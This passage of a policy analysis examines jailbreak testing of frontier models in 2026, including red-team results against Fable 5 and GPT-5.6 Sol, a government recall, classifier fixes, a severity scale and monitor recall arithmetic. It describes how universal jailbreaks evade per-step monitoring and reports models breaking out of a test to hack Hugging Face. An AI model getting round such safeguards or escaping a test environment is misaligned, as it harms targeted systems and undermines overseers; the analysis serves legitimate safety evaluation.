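Private firms also tested the safeguards, mostly on Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs found a jailbreak that let the model exploit a Firefox vulnerability, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The jailbreak did not generalise to other tasks, and about five more days produced no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware from the model and failed. ALICE completed none of its tasks but found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently. The bypass that led to the recall involved borderline requests of this kind.

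Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 published jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. This is stronger evidence about old jailbreaks than about what a skilled team can devise, since UK AISI got answers to single requests within hours.

Together, the tests are good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than Anthropic's earlier public models. An automated attacker that could retry for up to 400 turns completed 5% of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. The tests are weaker evidence that the safeguards could replace an access gate. The most successful team was still making progress, and Anthropic could have waited to see how far it would get.

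### What US agencies had tested by 9 June

Little is public about the US government's testing of the safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic names UK AISI and several companies as safeguard testers but no US agency. In its statement of 12 June, the company wrote that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and others in the weeks before launch to attack the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". It didn't say which agency took part, how many of those hours were the government's or what the government found.

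Accounts of how much the government knew also conflict. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic launched Fable 5 without briefing the government first. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified officials of the release date several times and that they hadn't objected. Sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for a new executive order on AI. Officials could hardly have given that warning without knowing a release was coming.

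President Trump had signed the order on 2 June, asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days later, so it could have given the full 30 days only by sharing the model before the order existed. The order also split testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The lack of a published American result is therefore poor evidence that nobody tested the model.

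On 30 June, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the launch safeguards and the updated version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say when they tested the launch version, so they may have done so during the recall. Most likely, US agencies knew about the launch and at least one had tried the safeguards, but there is no sign that any agency completed a formal review that the release depended on.

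### From launch to recall

Shortly after the launch, a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak. He said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. He also published what he said were the model's internal instructions.

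Anthropic examined his examples and rejected the claim. According to SecurityWeek, the company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained general, publicly available information. It added that the classifiers are separate from the model, so persuading the model not to refuse does not disable them. Its wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards. It is plausible that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, since a blocked request can return an answer from Opus 4.8 that a user might mistake for Fable 5's. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its review could find only misuse that its monitoring could detect.

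The second claim came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to give cyber help it should have refused, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

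On Friday 12 June the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a national security threat, with no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that it came from the Commerce Department. The letter required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

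The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, so some vetted defenders were still waiting for Mythos 5 the day before the public got Fable 5 back.

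Anthropic shut the model down less than five hours after the letter, which was possible only because it had never released the model's files. But the company couldn't enforce the nationality rule selectively, so the rule worked as a total ban. It also took the strongest defensive tool away from the people the original gate was meant to help.

### The dispute over severity

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request to look for the flaws but helped with another. The researchers then did several steps by hand to produce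 scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic's description differs slightly. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because a script that tests a repair often has to try the attack, but the later version sounds more serious.

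Anthropic's best argument is that less capable models could do the same work. Given the same problems, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic, the other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from bypassing Fable 5's safeguards in this way.

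Moussouris went further and denied that this was a bypass at all, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day. She has advised the US government on cybersecurity and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic chose her as the reviewer, but she described the experiment in enough detail that Amazon or the government could have contradicted her account.

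Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. The case of GPT-5.5 supports this. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model in April, but OpenAI released it anyway and the government let it stay on sale.

The case for the officials begins with Anthropic's own judgement that Fable 5 was too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety argued that if those safeguards are easy to bypass, the model could pose a foreseeable national security risk of the kind that would prompt a government to intervene if it came from another technology. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, it doesn't matter much that weaker models could produce the same outputs, because bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might expose much stronger abilities than bypassing GPT-5.5's.

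That official was right about writing exploits, at least on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 captured 34% of the steps and Mythos 5 captured 78%. Amazon's tests also don't settle the officials' worry, because they used known and planted flaws. Such flaws are suitable for testing whether a model will help, but they can't show how much it could do on harder targets. The weak results in the report could be due to easy test material as much as to a weak jailbreak.

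Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published evidence covers only reproducing Amazon's results, not testing whether the technique could do more. Using the same technique in the Firefox test would be one way to settle this. Opus 4.8 succeeds in that test 8.8% of the time and Mythos 5 succeeds 88.4% of the time. A score near 8.8% would support Anthropic's claim, while a score near 88.4% would mean that the gate around Mythos 5 had failed.

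Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, a much more alarming account than Moussouris's. The recall would be easy to defend if this were true, but the officials spoke anonymously. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details, and the company understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. CAISI's favourable view of the original safeguards also fits poorly with the officials' claim, although the public knows of that view only through Anthropic.

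The strongest public reason for caution came from UK AISI, whose findings had been in the system card since launch day. After a few days, a team of experts had got several malicious steps out of Fable 5 and thought it might soon get more. This finding is closer to what the officials feared than anything known about the Amazon report, but the officials focused on Amazon in their public explanations.

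The order may have been partly a response to worries about foreign access rather than jailbreaks, since it covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and didn't need to bypass them. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had got approval for a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Someone close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

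The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since earlier in the year over military use of its models. All of this makes the recall weak evidence of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was, though it doesn't prove that they used the jailbreak as a pretext.

Anthropic's conduct was also disputed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a recall would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. The 90-minute deadline is a point in Anthropic's favour, since training and testing a new classifier takes much longer. But Anthropic could have paused access for a few days while it built one, and Amazon had told it about the finding before the government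 called.

On the evidence available, Anthropic was probably right that the reported results were minor. Nobody has publicly shown that the technique gave access to Mythos-level hacking. The officials reasonably worried about what else it might unlock, but they could have addressed that worry by testing the technique on harder targets over a few days while the existing monitoring continued.

### The fix and what it cost

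During the recall, Anthropic trained a better classifier to detect the behaviour that Amazon had reported. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the rest don't reveal enough detail to help an attacker. If up to 1% of attempts get through and each is independent, an attacker who could retry freely would need at least 100 tries on average. An automated script could make that many tries easily, unless the blocks led to a ban. The attempts that get through matter little here because other models give the same help without a jailbreak, but the same block rate would be less reassuring for a universal jailbreak.

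The figure also covers only one technique. Anthropic designed the classifier to detect a kind of behaviour rather than particular wording, which should help against variations of the technique, but it published no results for those variations.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are among the main reasons people use Claude. Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Her first prediction was too pessimistic, since Anthropic did block the technique, but the extra false alarms support the second. The fix made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers, while they and any attacker could still get the withheld help from GPT-5.5.

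Anthropic defends such blocking as part of its safety margin. After the return, Anthropic set out four categories of cyber use:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits and penetration testing, which Fable 5 blocks because it can't tell professionals from criminals.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic wants to allow many of these but blocks a large fraction as a precaution.
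- Benign uses, such as fixing simple flaws and debugging, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

The safety margin consists mostly of the third category and part of the fourth. This margin gives the developer a chance to fix a weakness before anyone finds a way further in. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The margin is a sound reason not to treat every bypass as an emergency. The "minor" label also fits most of what is known about the Amazon report, because other models could also find the flaws. It fits the exploit demonstration less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. It makes an exception for finding vulnerabilities that other models can find, but lists none for exploits. By these published categories, the bypass arguably went past the margin in one case, even if the result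 was harmless.

The boundary also moves as other companies release stronger models. Once several public models can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic no longer counts finding it as high-risk. That is sensible, since blocking it only in Fable 5 would then hinder defenders and hardly affect attackers. But if every developer reasons this way, one company's careless release lowers the standard for all the others.

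### A scale for jailbreaks

In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic responded with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

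The level comes from adding up scores on four questions:

1. Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
2. Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
3. Ease of weaponisation: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

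Reviewers can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the process ends and it gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw publicly disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

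Scoring the Amazon report on this scale shows that much of the June dispute was about capability gain. If Anthropic's tests are right, the gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. If the bypass opened all of Mythos 5's cyber abilities, as officials told Fox Business, the first two scores would be close to the maximum and the finding would be serious or critical. A shared scale would have made this disagreement obvious at once, and might have led someone to run the test that could resolve it.

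But the rule about zero can underrate a jailbreak. Responsible researchers often demonstrate one on harmless material, as Amazon's did with known and planted flaws, and such a demonstration will show no capability gain even if the technique would also work on dangerous targets. Unless the scorers first try the jailbreak on harder tasks, their score will reflect the researchers' choice of examples. The developer is usually the only party able to run those tests quickly, but it has an interest in a low score, and the ban on lowering scores doesn't prevent the first score from being too low.

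Anthropic also promised to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. People who find a bypass can use the programme instead of contacting the Treasury, although Amazon had already reported its finding to Anthropic before Jassy spoke to Bessent.

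### Biology safeguards after the return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and research on a treatment can look like research on a weapon. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because it thought building a more precise classifier first would delay the release by weeks or months.

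Anthropic narrowed the block on 7 August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 can now help users with lab results, symptoms, coursework and some clinical tasks. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to a weaker model (by then Claude Opus 5), so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

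The post mentions no bypass of the biology safeguards since the return on 1 July. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the post is about false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no results from people trying to jailbreak it. Those results would be especially useful now that Anthropic has removed much of the safety margin in biology. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the new classifier is more likely to reach something dangerous than it was in June.

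## GPT-5.6 Sol, June–July 2026: a government-approved preview, clearance and jailbreaks known at launch

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. The model comes in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI released them to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026 and to everyone else on 9 July.

On release day, OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. In June, the US government had made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 over a bypass that was probably minor. Less than four weeks later, the government let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards had failed more seriously in tests. Officials have not said publicly whether they knew about those failures.

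### From the request to the release

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 for the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

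OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentions only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI said the same day that customers needed government clearance first. The company accepted the arrangement as the best route to a broad release within weeks, but objected to making it the long-term default, partly because the arrangement kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

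On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 broadly. CAISI had tested the model, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* also reports that the Commerce Department signed off. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop*, saying, "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that testing was voluntary under the 2 June executive order and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

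The official described the order correctly, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as a condition. The government had just forced a competitor to switch off its best model. OpenAI announced the release date only late on 7 July, after the testing. Quartz (2026) notes that a government-curated access list went beyond the voluntary framework. The law did not require clearance, but in practice OpenAI waited for it.

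The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as it took on average to patch one serious flaw found through Project Glasswing. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI disclosed neither the names nor the types of the 20 or so organisations given access. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they were companies that maintain critical software or just large customers. OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still work without constant interruptions. It did not present the preview mainly as a head start for defenders. The gate's value therefore depends mostly on what testers found during the preview and how much of it OpenAI fixed.

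### What the government tested and what it knew

Press reports of the clearance do not specify which tests CAISI ran. CAISI's agreement with OpenAI dates from 2024, and a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that an updated version was still in force. According to NIST, such agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. The agreements do not specify whether CAISI tests what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or both.

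CAISI certainly evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and probably measured its hacking skill, since that was the stated worry. It is unknown whether CAISI also tried to jailbreak the version that the public would get. It may have, because Axios' source said the administration wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards, and by Anthropic's account CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards around the same time. But the safeguards chapter of OpenAI's July system card describes tests by four private organisations and UK AISI, and none by CAISI.

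Measuring the skill would not have given a simple answer to whether Sol was "Mythos-like". OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, where Sol produced about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model for OpenAI, found it only level with GPT-5.5 or slightly better. Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts at Irregular's long attack scenarios, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the June system card, thezvi guessed that Sol was about a third of the way from its predecessor to Mythos.

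It is harder to establish what officials knew about the jailbreaks. The safeguards chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, has no section on UK AISI. OpenAI added one in a second card, dated 9 July. The clearance came between the two, so officials could not have read UK AISI's findings in either card before deciding.

Officials could have learned about the jailbreaks privately. OpenAI's experts were in Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and CAISI works closely with UK AISI. The two later published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. OpenAI also had a strong motive to tell officials, because it was about to publish the findings. If they had first read about universal jailbreaks two days after clearing the model, OpenAI would have risked the treatment Anthropic had just received. CAISI probably knew at least the outline, but neither the government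 nor OpenAI has confirmed this.

If the officials knew about the jailbreaks, they accepted Sol's release even though experts had repeatedly got past its safeguards and expected to do so again. That makes the recall of Fable 5 look inconsistent, though OpenAI's month of briefings and a belief that Sol was less dangerous than Mythos 5 may each explain some of the difference. If the officials did not know, they reviewed Sol without the most important available evidence about its safeguards, which a close ally's institute already had.

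### UK AISI's jailbreaks came before the launch

UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before the model was in public use, and the findings became public on release day. The launch-day version of the system card, dated 9 July, already lists the section on UK AISI's safeguards tests in its table of contents, so OpenAI did not add it later in response to a new discovery. The section also describes what OpenAI had done about the reported jailbreaks by launch.

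UK AISI tested Sol's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the safeguards before the testers tried again. In every round up to the launch, the testers found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public benchmarks. Fable 5's safeguards, by contrast, still stopped UK AISI's team from reliably completing long tasks when Anthropic released the model. The two tests differed in access and in time, so this is only a rough indication that Sol's safeguards were easier to bypass.

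UK AISI's grey-box access made its search for jailbreaks faster than an outsider's would be, because its testers could work out why an attempt had failed instead of guessing. The weakness is still real, however, and an outsider who learned of a working jailbreak from someone else would not have to repeat the search.

The four private organisations started on 3 June and worked for more than a month with similar inside information. They also looked for universal jailbreaks, in biology as well as cybersecurity. An attack counted only if it produced prohibited output on several different examples. OpenAI then tried the promising ones on longer tests, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, to see whether they still worked during agentic tasks.

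The review was much better at finding weaknesses than at removing them. OpenAI says it mitigated all the private testers' findings before launch. But for UK AISI's findings, it wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" reported, and added that the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

Nearly everything known about these tests comes from one paragraph by OpenAI. UK AISI's blog ran an article on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities in the spring, but by November it listed none devoted to GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI has not said how many rounds there were, when they took place, or how long the hardest jailbreak took. Without those details, "often within hours" doesn't show whether the fixes made jailbreaking harder. Testers might have needed two hours in the first round and two days in the last, which would mean the safeguards were improving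 quickly, or two hours every time, which would mean the fixes hardly mattered.

### What OpenAI's own numbers measure

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about a month on a thousand of them. The search could explore far more attacks than human testers, but the GPU hours don't measure how many kinds of attack it covered. A small team of people still found universal jailbreaks within hours, so the search either missed some important weaknesses or left OpenAI without a general fix for them.

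With blocking switched off, the best attack from this search barely changed Sol's score on CyberGym (83.0% with the jailbreak, 83.6% without). An attacker who got past the blocking would therefore have had the model's full capabilities. The comparison doesn't measure how hard it is to get past the blocking. CyberGym uses known flaws, so it also doesn't test whether a jailbroken model can find unknown ones or run a complete attack on a real network.

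The same attack at first solved 10.0% of the tasks with the safeguards on, so the safeguards prevented about seven in eight of the successes it would otherwise have had. The later fall to 0% is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found, though zero successes in, say, 300 tasks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%.

The 0% also covers only one attack, which OpenAI had used to decide what to strengthen, so it is weak evidence about other attacks. OpenAI reported the 0% in the preview card on 26 June. If UK AISI held any of its rounds after that date, its testers found universal jailbreaks in a system that had already scored 0% on this attack.

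The monitoring system had a recall of 80.6%, meaning it flagged that share of the dangerous cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set and missed about one in five. OpenAI built the set from borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations in real use, cases from its own investigations and synthetic examples. Recall is probably higher on ordinary malicious requests, most of which are less ambiguous, but it could be much lower against someone actively trying to fool the monitor. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

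This number fell by a point during the preview, from the 81.6% OpenAI reported on 26 June. Recall on users' prompts rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, while recall on the model's answers fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. These changes may be too small to mean much. OpenAI also found that the part of the system that reasons about dangerous answers performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, and that Sol without the surrounding safeguards resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5.

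One change between the two cards does suggest more caution. In July, OpenAI described a "more conservative approach" to adaptive attacks and said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Neither statement was among the June card's main points. The extra blocking should make an attacker's work slower and more conspicuous. It also affects some defenders, although users whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model. But the tenfold figure measures only the volume blocked. A universal jailbreak makes harmful requests look acceptable to the safeguards, so a system can block far more requests and still miss the jailbroken ones.

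### Does a long attack need many jailbreaks?

OpenAI argues that, even with imperfect monitoring, an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every step of a long attack is unlikely to finish it. The recall figure allows a numerical test of this argument.

If the monitor catches each harmful step 80.6% of the time, independently of the other steps, and one catch ends the attack, then a one-step attack succeeds 19.4% of the time and a three-step attack succeeds 0.7% of the time (0.194 × 0.194 × 0.194). But if a universal jailbreak has a 19.4% chance of fooling the monitor at every step and otherwise fails at the first, a three-step attack succeeds as often as a one-step attack.

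| Harmful steps in the attack | Chance of finishing if every step is an independent test | Chance of finishing if one jailbreak works at every step or at none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| 10 | about 1 in 13 million | 19.4% |

Both columns are simplifications. The recall figure comes from a fixed test set and may not apply to jailbroken requests at all. The calculation still shows how much of the protection depends on assuming that the monitor's misses at each step are independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because it exploits the same weakness each time, so once it gets past the monitor at the first step, it is much more likely to get past it at the second.

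OpenAI's search provides evidence of this. Before the extra protections, the best jailbreak it found completed 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks, which can involve hundreds of exchanges between the model and its tools. If a task took 200 exchanges and the safeguards judged each one independently, a 10.0% completion rate means they could have caught only about 1% of the exchanges, far below 80.6%. Many of the exchanges probably looked harmless, such as opening a file or running a program, and the jailbreak disguised the rest in a similar way. OpenAI has since blocked that attack, but UK AISI's jailbreaks also lasted through long tasks.

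The argument works better against narrow jailbreaks, particularly when OpenAI bans persistent attackers. At a catch rate of 80.6%, an attacker who can retry each of 50 harmful steps until it gets through would need about 258 attempts on average, and the monitor would block about 208 of them. That many blocks should be easy to notice, and OpenAI could close the account long before the attack was finished. A universal jailbreak that works produces few blocks, so it also weakens the account monitoring that is supposed to catch what the classifiers miss.

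A second version of OpenAI's argument does not depend on the monitor. Even a fully jailbroken Sol is limited by its own skill, and in OpenAI's tests it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. thezvi found this convincing because an attacker who can't use the model to link the parts of an attack still has to do a substantial share of the work, and so guessed that the safeguards were robust enough in practice for now. That review was based on the June card, before OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI's jailbreaks could last through long tasks. Those findings undermine the claim that safeguards would stop attackers from linking the parts, but they don't change the limits of Sol's own skill.

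How much these limits protect people depends on the target. OpenAI designed its safeguards around three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets malicious code spread by itself, and a multibillion-dollar attack on international banking. Such operations need money, hardware and experienced people as well as a good model. OpenAI also wants to stop small groups with moderate skill from attacking large numbers of poorly protected systems. The argument from long chains is weakest for these attacks because they need fewer steps. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 made significant gains in work that attackers could potentially do at scale against such systems.

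The argument is a good reason not to panic over a narrow jailbreak, but it is little reassurance about the kind UK AISI found.

### The gate that stayed closed

The restricted preview ended on 9 July, but OpenAI kept a trusted-access tier for the most sensitive functions. The public version of Sol blocks large-scale agentic searches for vulnerabilities and the development of exploits that combine several flaws. Verified users can do more of this work through Trusted Access for Cyber, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Permitted uses include checking whether a reported vulnerability is real and building tools to detect attacks.

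Individuals verify their identity and request access, while organisations apply for their teams. Individual members must also turn on extra account security or they lose the most capable cyber models and return to the ordinary version. OpenAI still monitors trusted users and blocks the most dangerous categories of help. A separate biology programme admits organisations after checking the institution and its planned use.

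GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised version for trusted cyber work, completed 95.0% of advanced cyber requests, compared with 1.5% for the public Sol. As with GPT-5.5-Cyber, the difference probably reflects refusals and restrictions much more than capability.

The 1.5% completion rate is the best sign that Sol's hacking skill was still gated after 9 July. A member of the public who asks plainly for advanced cyber help will almost never get it, while a verified defender nearly always will. But the rate doesn't measure how often a skilled attacker could make the model comply. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks would give an attacker a way to get closer to a defender's level of access without being verified.

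The tier also means that someone who takes over a trusted account gets the more permissive model without a jailbreak, much as the Discord group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The extra account security is meant to prevent this, and OpenAI says it is also taking steps to keep out high-risk organisations and users in high-risk jurisdictions. These measures can't stop a verified person from misusing the model, so OpenAI still has to monitor its trusted users.

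For defenders, a lasting tier has an advantage over a 13-day preview because a small security firm that never had a chance of being among the first 20 can apply later and keep its access. Since OpenAI can offer professionals a more permissive version, it can also block more requests in the public one with less disruption to legitimate work. Some legitimate work will still be disrupted, because some people who fix vulnerabilities will lack the documents or the patience to get verified.

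### The search for a bypass after 9 July

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed bypass of Sol's live safeguards since its public release. In an analysis for Forkast, a news site about AI agents, Callahan wrote that the safeguards "keep breaking", but the jailbreaks cited are those that UK AISI found before the launch. Callahan is right that companies building agents on Sol also take on its hacking ability, so a jailbreak of Sol could affect their products too.

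The most serious incident that summer came in July, when Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test and hacked another company, the AI platform Hugging Face, without any outside user having jailbroken them. The hack bears on OpenAI's case for releasing Sol, which rested partly on the finding that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level of hacking skill. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) cites AI safety experts who thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development. The hack is weaker evidence about Sol alone because the stronger model took part, but it should still reduce confidence that the limits of Sol's skill make up for imperfect safeguards.

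OpenAI later disclosed further incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations. In UK AISI's case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. These events show how models behave with fewer restrictions, but they are not bypasses of the safeguards ordinary users face.

The lack of a confirmed bypass is only weak evidence that the safeguards worked. OpenAI has a team that reproduces and fixes newly reported jailbreaks, but no obligation to announce each one. A criminal with a working jailbreak would keep it secret. When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August, it reported using the same safeguards as in July but did not say how they had performed during a month of public use. Since UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks, it is more likely that some existed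 after release and stayed private than that none remained.

Outsiders may also learn less about later models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might not let the institute test their new releases. UK AISI had produced the most informative public evidence about the safeguards of GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Sol. Without its tests of Sol, the public record on release day would have been mainly OpenAI's 0% figure and the company's assurance that it had dealt with everything the private testers found.

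## Tests of models already in public use

The jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all of models from two companies, and the testers who found the most serious ones had those companies' help. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on public models from four developers, using the access any paying customer has. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the flagship models of Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, and none for Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

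The earlier cases involve the best-defended models FAR.AI tested, so they are not typical. An attacker willing to use another company's model would have had a much easier time.

### How FAR.AI tested the models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in two rounds. In the week of 29 June they attacked Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did badly, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which held up. In the week of 13 July they added the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5.

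The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team fixed every attack in advance and never adjusted it to a model's responses.

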